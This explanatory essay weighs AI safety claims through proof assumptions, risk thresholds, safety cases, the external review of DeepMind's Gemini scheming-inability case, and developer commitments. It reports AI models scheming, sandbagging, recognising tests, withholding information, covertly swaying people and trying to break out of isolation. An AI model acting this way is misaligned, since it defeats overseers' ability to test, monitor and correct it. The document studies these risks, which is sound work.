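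But it would still rest on assumptions:

| Part | What the proof assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The list contains every dangerous sequence | Someone designs a new pathogen |
| World model | The description covers every route to harm | A customer orders two harmless fragments and joins them |
| Hardware | The machine runs the code that the engineers verified | Someone tampers with the chip |

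Suppose the engineers are 99 per cent sure of each of the three assumptions, and the assumptions are independent. Even with a flawless proof, they should be only about 97 per cent sure that the machine is safe. To become more confident, they would have to study pathogens, customers and chips, and rely on tests, records and what other people report.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase a device's cryptographic keys, but they say that proving such sensors would catch every physically possible attack is an unsolved problem.

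Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe for n steps within the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If an AI system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, its guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps but only about 37 per cent over a million.

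The specification is probably the hardest part for a general-purpose system. A list of sequences is easy to define precisely, but "never give harmful advice" is hard to define because people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could substitute something measurable, such as whether users complain, but a capable system might then find advice that harms people without making them complain.

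### Whether such proofs are feasible

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the real world is too messy for strong proofs, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* made the same point about biology, where scientists still don't know what much of our RNA does. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

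In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro accepted most of these points but drew a different conclusion. He expects people to face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems to become much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would help find proofs but would not by itself fill the gaps in biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer more directly that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow for a range of things a person might do instead of predicting one of them. But the more possibilities the verifier has to consider, the fewer useful actions it can approve. They also argue that if an AI can carry out a complicated plan to seize control, accurate world models must be possible. However, an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. Their best reply is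 that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least exposes those assumptions to criticism.

AI has improved quickly at the mathematical part of the work. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which researchers automatically extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network and proved that it works for all numbers. *A benchmark for vericoding*, which he and other researchers published in 2025, tested whether language models could write programs and prove that the programs met a specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use.

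In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and finding the proof. If AI takes over both, the main difficulty will be deciding what to prove and checking whether the world model is accurate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists specification, verification and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as research priorities.

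### Getting it right on the first try

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a stricter conclusion about superintelligence without asking for a proof. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligence that escaped control could stop them from trying again, so their methods would have to work on the first system capable of stopping them.

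In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares doubt people will get enough attempts at alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals people intend. They do not think alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky also does not expect mathematics to help in the way Tegmark hopes. In his 2026 essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he writes that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe, even in principle.

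Several researchers have answered versions of the first-try argument by pointing to what developers can learn from weaker systems. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks has suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let developers study the problem. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied experiments are useful, and that the question is whether developers will learn enough from them.

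Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how strongly tests on weaker systems can support the claim that a safety method would work on a superintelligence. Suppose a method that would work has a 99 per cent chance of passing such tests. If a method that would fail has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and a pass raises a 50 per cent credence that the method would work to only 52 per cent. If a method that would fail has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the ratio is 9.9, and the credence rises to 91 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence from weaker systems is closer to the first case, and Christiano is more hopeful. Having only one try with a superintelligence does not settle which of them is right.

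It does show that failure would be permanent, which justifies a very high trust threshold for the same reason that ruin does. How likely failure is remains a separate question. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's arguments don't support a probability above 98 per cent. A review in Lawfare names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

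### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by Tegmark, released a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

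These conditions do not require certainty. Scientists broadly agree that vaccines and airliners are safe, although both occasionally kill people. But the signatories interpret the conditions differently, as shown by the comments that the institute's Chase Hardin collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Russell asks for "adequate safety measures". Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wants nobody to release the technology until its developers know that it "cannot escape human control". Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Taken literally, Wolfsthal's and Bengio's standards are perfectionist. Bengio probably does not mean his literally, since he is one of Dalrymple's co-authors and so has endorsed a programme that accepts limits on probability.

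The prohibition could still last a very long time, because experts such as LeCun and Yampolskiy are far from a consensus and some may never join one.

The condition about public support gives a say to the people who would bear the risk, however likely or unlikely a disaster is. They are in a similar position to pedestrians who share a road with self-driving cars. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for the prohibition, so polls by other organisations with different questions would be a useful check.

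### Setting a limit on risk

A government could set a maximum risk instead of waiting for a consensus. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three kinds of limit. A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training a model. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use this threshold only to select models for closer examination. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It can be a number or a phrase such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", although regulators rarely use phrases alone.

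Risk thresholds are the best of the three in principle, because they limit what people actually care about. Setting them in advance also makes it harder for a company that has spent heavily on a model to decide that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the latter to make decisions.

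Suppose a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If ten groups a year would use the model to attempt an attack, it may add about 0.01 points to each group's chance of success. Researchers would then look for the capability level at which a model gives that much help, and the developer would have to add safeguards before its model reached that threshold. If 100 groups would try, the model may add only about 0.001 points per group. Nobody knows the number of groups well, so the threshold depends heavily on a guess.

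Companies have mostly followed the second half of this advice. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 had published safety frameworks by November 2025, and that the number had more than doubled during the year. These frameworks generally rely on capabilities. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities and may add numerical risk estimates. They can therefore comply without saying how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept.

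### One in a hundred million

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades companies' safety practices. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Russell as looking for proof that companies can "reduce the annual risk of control loss to one in a hundred million". He complained that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and can neither justify nor improve those figures.

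Russell's limit is extremely strict but not perfectionist, even though he used the word "proof". If the risk stayed at one in a hundred million a year, the chance of losing control within a century would be about one in a million. By the threshold formula, the limit is right if losing control would be about a hundred million times as bad as going without the technology for a year. Someone who thought it only a million times as bad would accept a risk of one in a million a year.

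Russell described his figure as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. In the earlier interview, he took one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a meltdown and reasoned that the limit for extinction should be ten to a hundred times stricter. The comparison is rather loose, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff aim only to keep damage to a reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years. But his limit could still be reasonable, because extinction would be so much worse than a meltdown.

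The developers' own estimates are far above this limit. A 10 per cent risk spread over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, which is a million times too high. No developer could show by testing alone that a system met the limit, because by the rule of three it would take 300 million years of operation without a loss of control to show that the yearly risk was below one in a hundred million. Most of the evidence would have to come from the system's design, which helps to explain why Russell supports guaranteed safe AI.

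### If others would build it anyway

A developer that cannot meet any of these limits may argue that it should be judged only on its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what would exist without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend this approach for models that anyone can download. They want researchers to compare the help a criminal gets from such a model with the help already available from web searches and other tools. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic used similar reasoning to say that it might lower its own requirements if another company was passing a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

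The comparison is sensible, but the added risk is not always small just because others would do it anyway. Suppose five careless developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a sixth, more careful company has a 1 per cent chance, and the risks are independent.

| What the careful company does | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 9.6% |
| Takes the place of one careless developer | 8.7% |
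| Joins the other five | 10.5% |
| Joins, and competition raises each rival's risk to 2.5 per cent | 12.8% |
| Joins, and its rivals copy its safeguards, which cuts each one's risk to 1.5 per cent | 8.2% |

A careful AI company makes the world safer if it replaces a worse developer or improves the others, and more dangerous if it merely joins the race or speeds it up. Outsiders should ask for evidence of which is happening, since the company has a financial reason to believe that its presence helps.

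Philosophers have long argued about this kind of excuse. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that anyone who considers only the consequences will find it obvious that George should accept, and will miss how much it matters that George is responsible for his own actions. In 1975 Jonathan Glover raised a different problem, in which a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but together the bandits take the villagers' lunch.

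AI regulators could make the bandits' mistake if they compared each model only with the one before it. If each model were allowed to raise the risk of catastrophe by up to 1 percentage point, ten models that each added 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would add 9 points. Regulators can prevent this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline or by limiting the total increase.

The right alternative also depends on who is deciding. One company cannot stop its rivals, so it has to compare a world in which it develops advanced AI with one in which only they do. A government can stop every developer in its territory, and several governments together might stop them all. The developers' prediction that the others will carry on could also be self-fulfilling. If all six would stop provided that the others did, the prediction is correct only because nobody has arranged for them to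 stop together.

### The standard or the size of the risk

One way to tell these disagreements apart is to ask who would change their mind if convinced that the yearly risk of losing control was one in a billion. That risk would meet Russell's limit. Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligence because they expect it to end in disaster, so their disagreement with their critics is also mainly about the size of the risk. Tegmark has moved between the perfectionist and probabilistic standards. In 2023 he and Omohundro wrote that only mathematical proof gives absolutely trustworthy information, but in his talk he said that advanced AI should be illegal without "quantitative safety bounds at least". Only someone who took Wolfsthal's wording literally would still have to reject advanced AI at that level of risk.

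Dickson and Omohundro disagree about what people can prove, which is a question about evidence. A person could agree with Dickson and still adopt Russell's limit, but would then have little hope that anyone would meet it soon.

The choice of standard matters less if the risk really is about 10 per cent. A person following the threshold formula should accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe only if the catastrophe would be less than nine times as bad as going without the technology. Hardly anyone thinks human extinction would be that mild. Developers who believe their own estimates therefore cannot justify going ahead just by rejecting perfectionism. They have to show that the risk would be about as high, or higher, if they stopped.

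## Examining the evidence behind an AI safety claim

AI developers rarely publish an argument that advanced AI is worth its risks. They more often make a smaller claim, such as that one model is safe enough to release. To judge such a claim, an outsider needs to know which model and use it covers, what would count as harm, why the evidence supports the claim, what could defeat the argument, and how confident the developer is.

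A developer can present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. This standard does not require perfect safety, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

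### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a water company claims that its tap water is safe to drink, and its evidence is a year of clean samples from the treatment works. The argument is the reason to think that clean water at the works means clean water at the tap, perhaps that the pipes are sealed. A cracked main would be a defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, because the tap water could make people ill even if every sample was accurate.

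Safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can trace most hazards to particular parts. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour changes with its instructions, tools and further training. A firm that builds a product on another company's model may not hear about an update. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, warns that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change.

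Developers mostly rely on a few kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model could not cause the harm even if the model or its user tried. These arguments tend to fail as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each could not rule out through testing that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. All three added safeguards as a precaution.

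Once a developer can no longer show that its AI system is incapable of causing serious harm, it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent that harm. Persistent attackers can get past safeguards, and a single fault can disable several of them at once. Bengio and colleagues also report important gaps in the evidence about how well AI safeguards work in real use.

A developer can also argue that a new system is no more dangerous than one people already accept. Lee and colleagues point out that the accepted system may never have gone through formal certification. A hospital may replace its old software with an AI system that makes no more mistakes, but if nobody knows how many patients the old software harmed, the hospital has learned little about how safe the new system is.

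### How doubts add up

Suppose an inability argument has five premises: the tested version is the one people will use, the harm requires the tested ability, the tests measure that ability, the model did its best on them, and it will not gain the ability before the next round of tests. If a reader is 95 per cent sure of each premise and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is

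0.95⁵ = 77 per cent

To be 95 per cent sure that five independent premises are all true, a reader would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each. If the premises are not independent and the reader is 95 per cent sure of each, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 75 per cent, if no two can be false together, to 95 per cent, if they can only be false together.

The 77 per cent is the probability that all the premises are true, not the probability that the model is safe. If one premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the safety case no longer shows that it is. A developer can raise the figure by finding independent evidence for an existing premise, but adding another premise can only lower it.

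### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this argument from outside the company.

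DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them. It would have to match the stealthiest humans, because ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from Gemini's poor results that the model lacked the abilities needed for scheming.

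Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately to avoid influencing one another, then mapped the system, worked out how it could cause harm and searched each step for defeaters. They tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to believe their own conclusion. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for an unusually clear argument.

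The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" in DeepMind's case meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined severe harm either, so they defined it as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The main claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which is broader than a claim about scheming.

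The reviewers then questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents that involved no concealment, so neither shows what a scheming model would do. But the CrowdStrike outage does show that one change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage, so a person or model that wanted such an outcome might not need much stealth.

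A model might also need less situational awareness than DeepMind assumed, because its instructions, its memory or a careless employee could supply the information it lacks. Confidence in Gemini's safety depends heavily on whether severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness or only one of them. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that Gemini lacks stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two judgements are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, they can be 99 per cent sure that Gemini is safe, because it only has to lack one. If either ability is enough, they can be only 81 per cent sure, because Gemini has to lack both.

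The tests were also weaker evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's conclusion and that two others counted weakly against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

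DeepMind could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model sandbagged on both sets of tests, both results would be wrong for the same reason. If half of the 10 per cent doubt about each ability came from this possibility, the 99 per cent confidence that Gemini lacks at least one ability would fall to about 95 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted half of them. For example, it had acknowledged that an AI can act faster than a person can check, and that companies have financial reasons to oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff. DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

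The reviewers declined to assess overall confidence in the case because they thought its logic had to be sound first. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They considered publishing likelihood ratios but decided against it because the numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

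Their standard was strict but not perfectionist. Their method, Assurance 2.0, allows a doubt to remain in a finished case if someone has estimated and accepted the remaining risk. They objected that DeepMind had not done this. They argued that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, but they did not argue that it would.

The review may be too harsh in applying the standard for a decision to deploy a model, since the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or published it as research. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review does not include a reply. The case was meant to cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for four months, so it is no longer evidence about Google's current models.

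### What tests can and cannot show

In most AI evaluations, a model that does badly on a test may still have the tested ability in real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel adds that results are less reliable for systems of several AI agents than for single models, because more things can affect the outcome.

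Time is another limit. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release, but received only four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A short test can still produce strong evidence of a problem, but if it finds none, it may have missed one.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise tests. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 5 per cent of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests, and a safe model would never misbehave. If the dangerous model recognises none of 100 test scenarios, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through them without misbehaving, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 170 in favour of safety. If it recognises 90 of the scenarios and behaves well in those,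 its chance of a clean result rises to 60 per cent, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.7.

| Scenarios the dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence that the model is safe, from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 170 | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 13 | 93% |
| 90 | 60% | 1.7 | 63% |
| All | 100% | 1 | 50% |

For the cases in the last two rows, evaluators would do better to make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much.

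OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research met this problem when they tried to reduce scheming in AI models. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. In their tests, the share of cases in which it deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement. Newer models have made evaluators more worried. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

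Developers can look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI calls this monitorability and measures it during training and before release. But OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If a developer uses the chain of thought both to interpret its tests and to catch misbehaviour after release, this weakens both parts of its safety case.

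Tests are still useful. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve any long-term goal beyond the task. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Outsiders who ignore them would usually have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the developer's reputation.

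### What "very low" risk means

Most readers of a developer's safety claims see a short rating rather than a full argument. The rating usually appears in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic has worded its ratings almost identically for several models in 2026. Its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The later system cards rated "alignment risk", a closely related category.

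Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the ratings of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in his reviews, *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Claude Opus 5*.

| Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
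| Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |

Anthropic says the risk rose, but it kept the label "very low". The label gives no range, so the risk could have gone from one in a million to one in a thousand and still been called "very low". Someone who would accept the smaller risk but not the larger one cannot use the label to decide whether the current risk is acceptable. If Anthropic changed the label to "low" in a future card, outsiders would learn that it thought the risk had grown, but not by how much.

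Mowshowitz argues that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than the models' capabilities, so the risk will keep rising. Nobody can measure either rate precisely, but Anthropic's comparisons with its earlier models are consistent with his judgement. He adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against his view, which follows from the rule of three.

Anthropic supported the Opus 5 rating partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. It judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall and found no new worrying behaviour. This reasoning is sound if the rating of Fable 5 was right, but any mistake in that rating carries over to Opus 5.

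A rating also depends on what the developer leaves out. The Opus 4.6 report excludes cases in which a person's deliberate misuse plays a central role, so its rating doesn't cover the risk of terrorists using the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released to outsiders. It covers models the company uses internally only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

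Labels commit a developer to more when they trigger duties. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the model's capability is "Critical". These thresholds are for capability, not risk. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, but an outsider can at least check whether it named any safeguards.

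The exact wording of a commitment matters too. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 described a commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after its first corrections to the card, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", to match the original commitment. The correction was accurate, but the added word means that whether the commitment applies to a model depends on someone deciding if that model counts as frontier.

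### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case that a developer writes just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

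The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which they will block further progress. The automated graders that score a model's work should not have access to its chain of thought, since the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns a higher score. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a training run before it causes harm. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

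By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announces that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. It also says that OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The announcement shows that OpenAI has a process, but outsiders would need to read the safety cases to judge whether the arguments are any good.

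A developer can test a finished model before releasing it, but cannot test what a model still in training will become after another month. A safety case for continuing training therefore has to rely more on containment than a case for release does. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, that is good evidence that the isolation would contain models of similar ability, but weaker evidence that it would contain a more capable successor.

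On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring all leading developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to help decide where to set such thresholds.

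InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports several problems with this measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have. Until someone settles those questions, each developer will decide whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

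### Telling an uncertain claim from an unsupported one

A claim is uncertain if the evidence makes it more likely but leaves real doubt. A claim is unsupported if the developer would probably have obtained the same evidence had the claim been false, or has not explained why the evidence bears on it. A reader can judge whether an uncertain claim is likely enough to meet a threshold for trust. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the evidence offered for it should barely change the reader's confidence.

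| Question | Uncertain but supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and use does the claim cover? | The developer names the version, its tools and its users, and lists changes that would end the claim. | The developer calls "the model" safe without describing how people will use it. |
| What counts as harm? | The developer gives a size, such as a number of deaths, even if others would choose a different one. | The developer rules out "severe harm" without defining it. |
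| What links the evidence to the claim? | The developer explains how the tests resemble real use and where they differ. | The developer lists test scores and leaves readers to infer that the model is safe. |
| Could the model have hidden an ability? | The developer reports how often the model recognised tests and what it did to discourage sandbagging. | The developer treats a low score as proof that the model lacks the ability. |
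| What could defeat the argument? | The developer estimates the risk that each remaining doubt leaves and explains why it is acceptable. | The developer lists its doubts and then reasons as if it had answered them. |
| How confident is the developer? | The developer gives a range, however wide, and identifies the weakest premise. | The developer calls the risk "very low" without giving a range or a reason. |
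| What would change its mind? | The developer names a test result or incident that would make it withdraw the claim. | The developer could reconcile any result with the claim. |

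## Judging the developer that makes the claim

Outsiders depend on an AI developer for most of the evidence behind its safety claims. The developer decides which tests to publish, usually hears of an incident first, and can change its own rules. So anyone relying on its claims has to judge the developer the way the newcomer judged the water company, by its promises, its conduct when honesty would hurt it, its incentives, and the people who check it.

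### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

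OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, but a company that guarded its weights well and kept quiet about it would score zero. It might have a good reason for keeping quiet, since details of its defences could help a thief. A company could also earn a point with a document that nobody outside it had checked. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely do not develop models.

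OpenAI scored 83 per cent, or 25 points out of 30, but many of those points, like the water company's newsletters, took little effort. The questions include whether a company supports education about AI and whether it advances safety research, which most large developers would do anyway. Guarding model weights costs money and brings little publicity, so a good record there would have been better evidence of trustworthiness. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

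### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public information and the companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety.

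The low grades partly reflect how demanding the reviewers were. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so readers should not treat it as a neutral judge of the industry. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. One of them, Mistral, objected that the framework did not suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

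The index is more useful for its reviewers' conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on risk.

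Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That could be true, as the earlier example of six developers showed. Critics reply that companies are abandoning voluntary limits before governments have put anything durable in their place. Under the new condition, Anthropic promises to stop mainly when it has a large lead and would therefore lose little by pausing. The old pledge was worth more because it applied when rivals were close behind, which is when a company most wants to continue.

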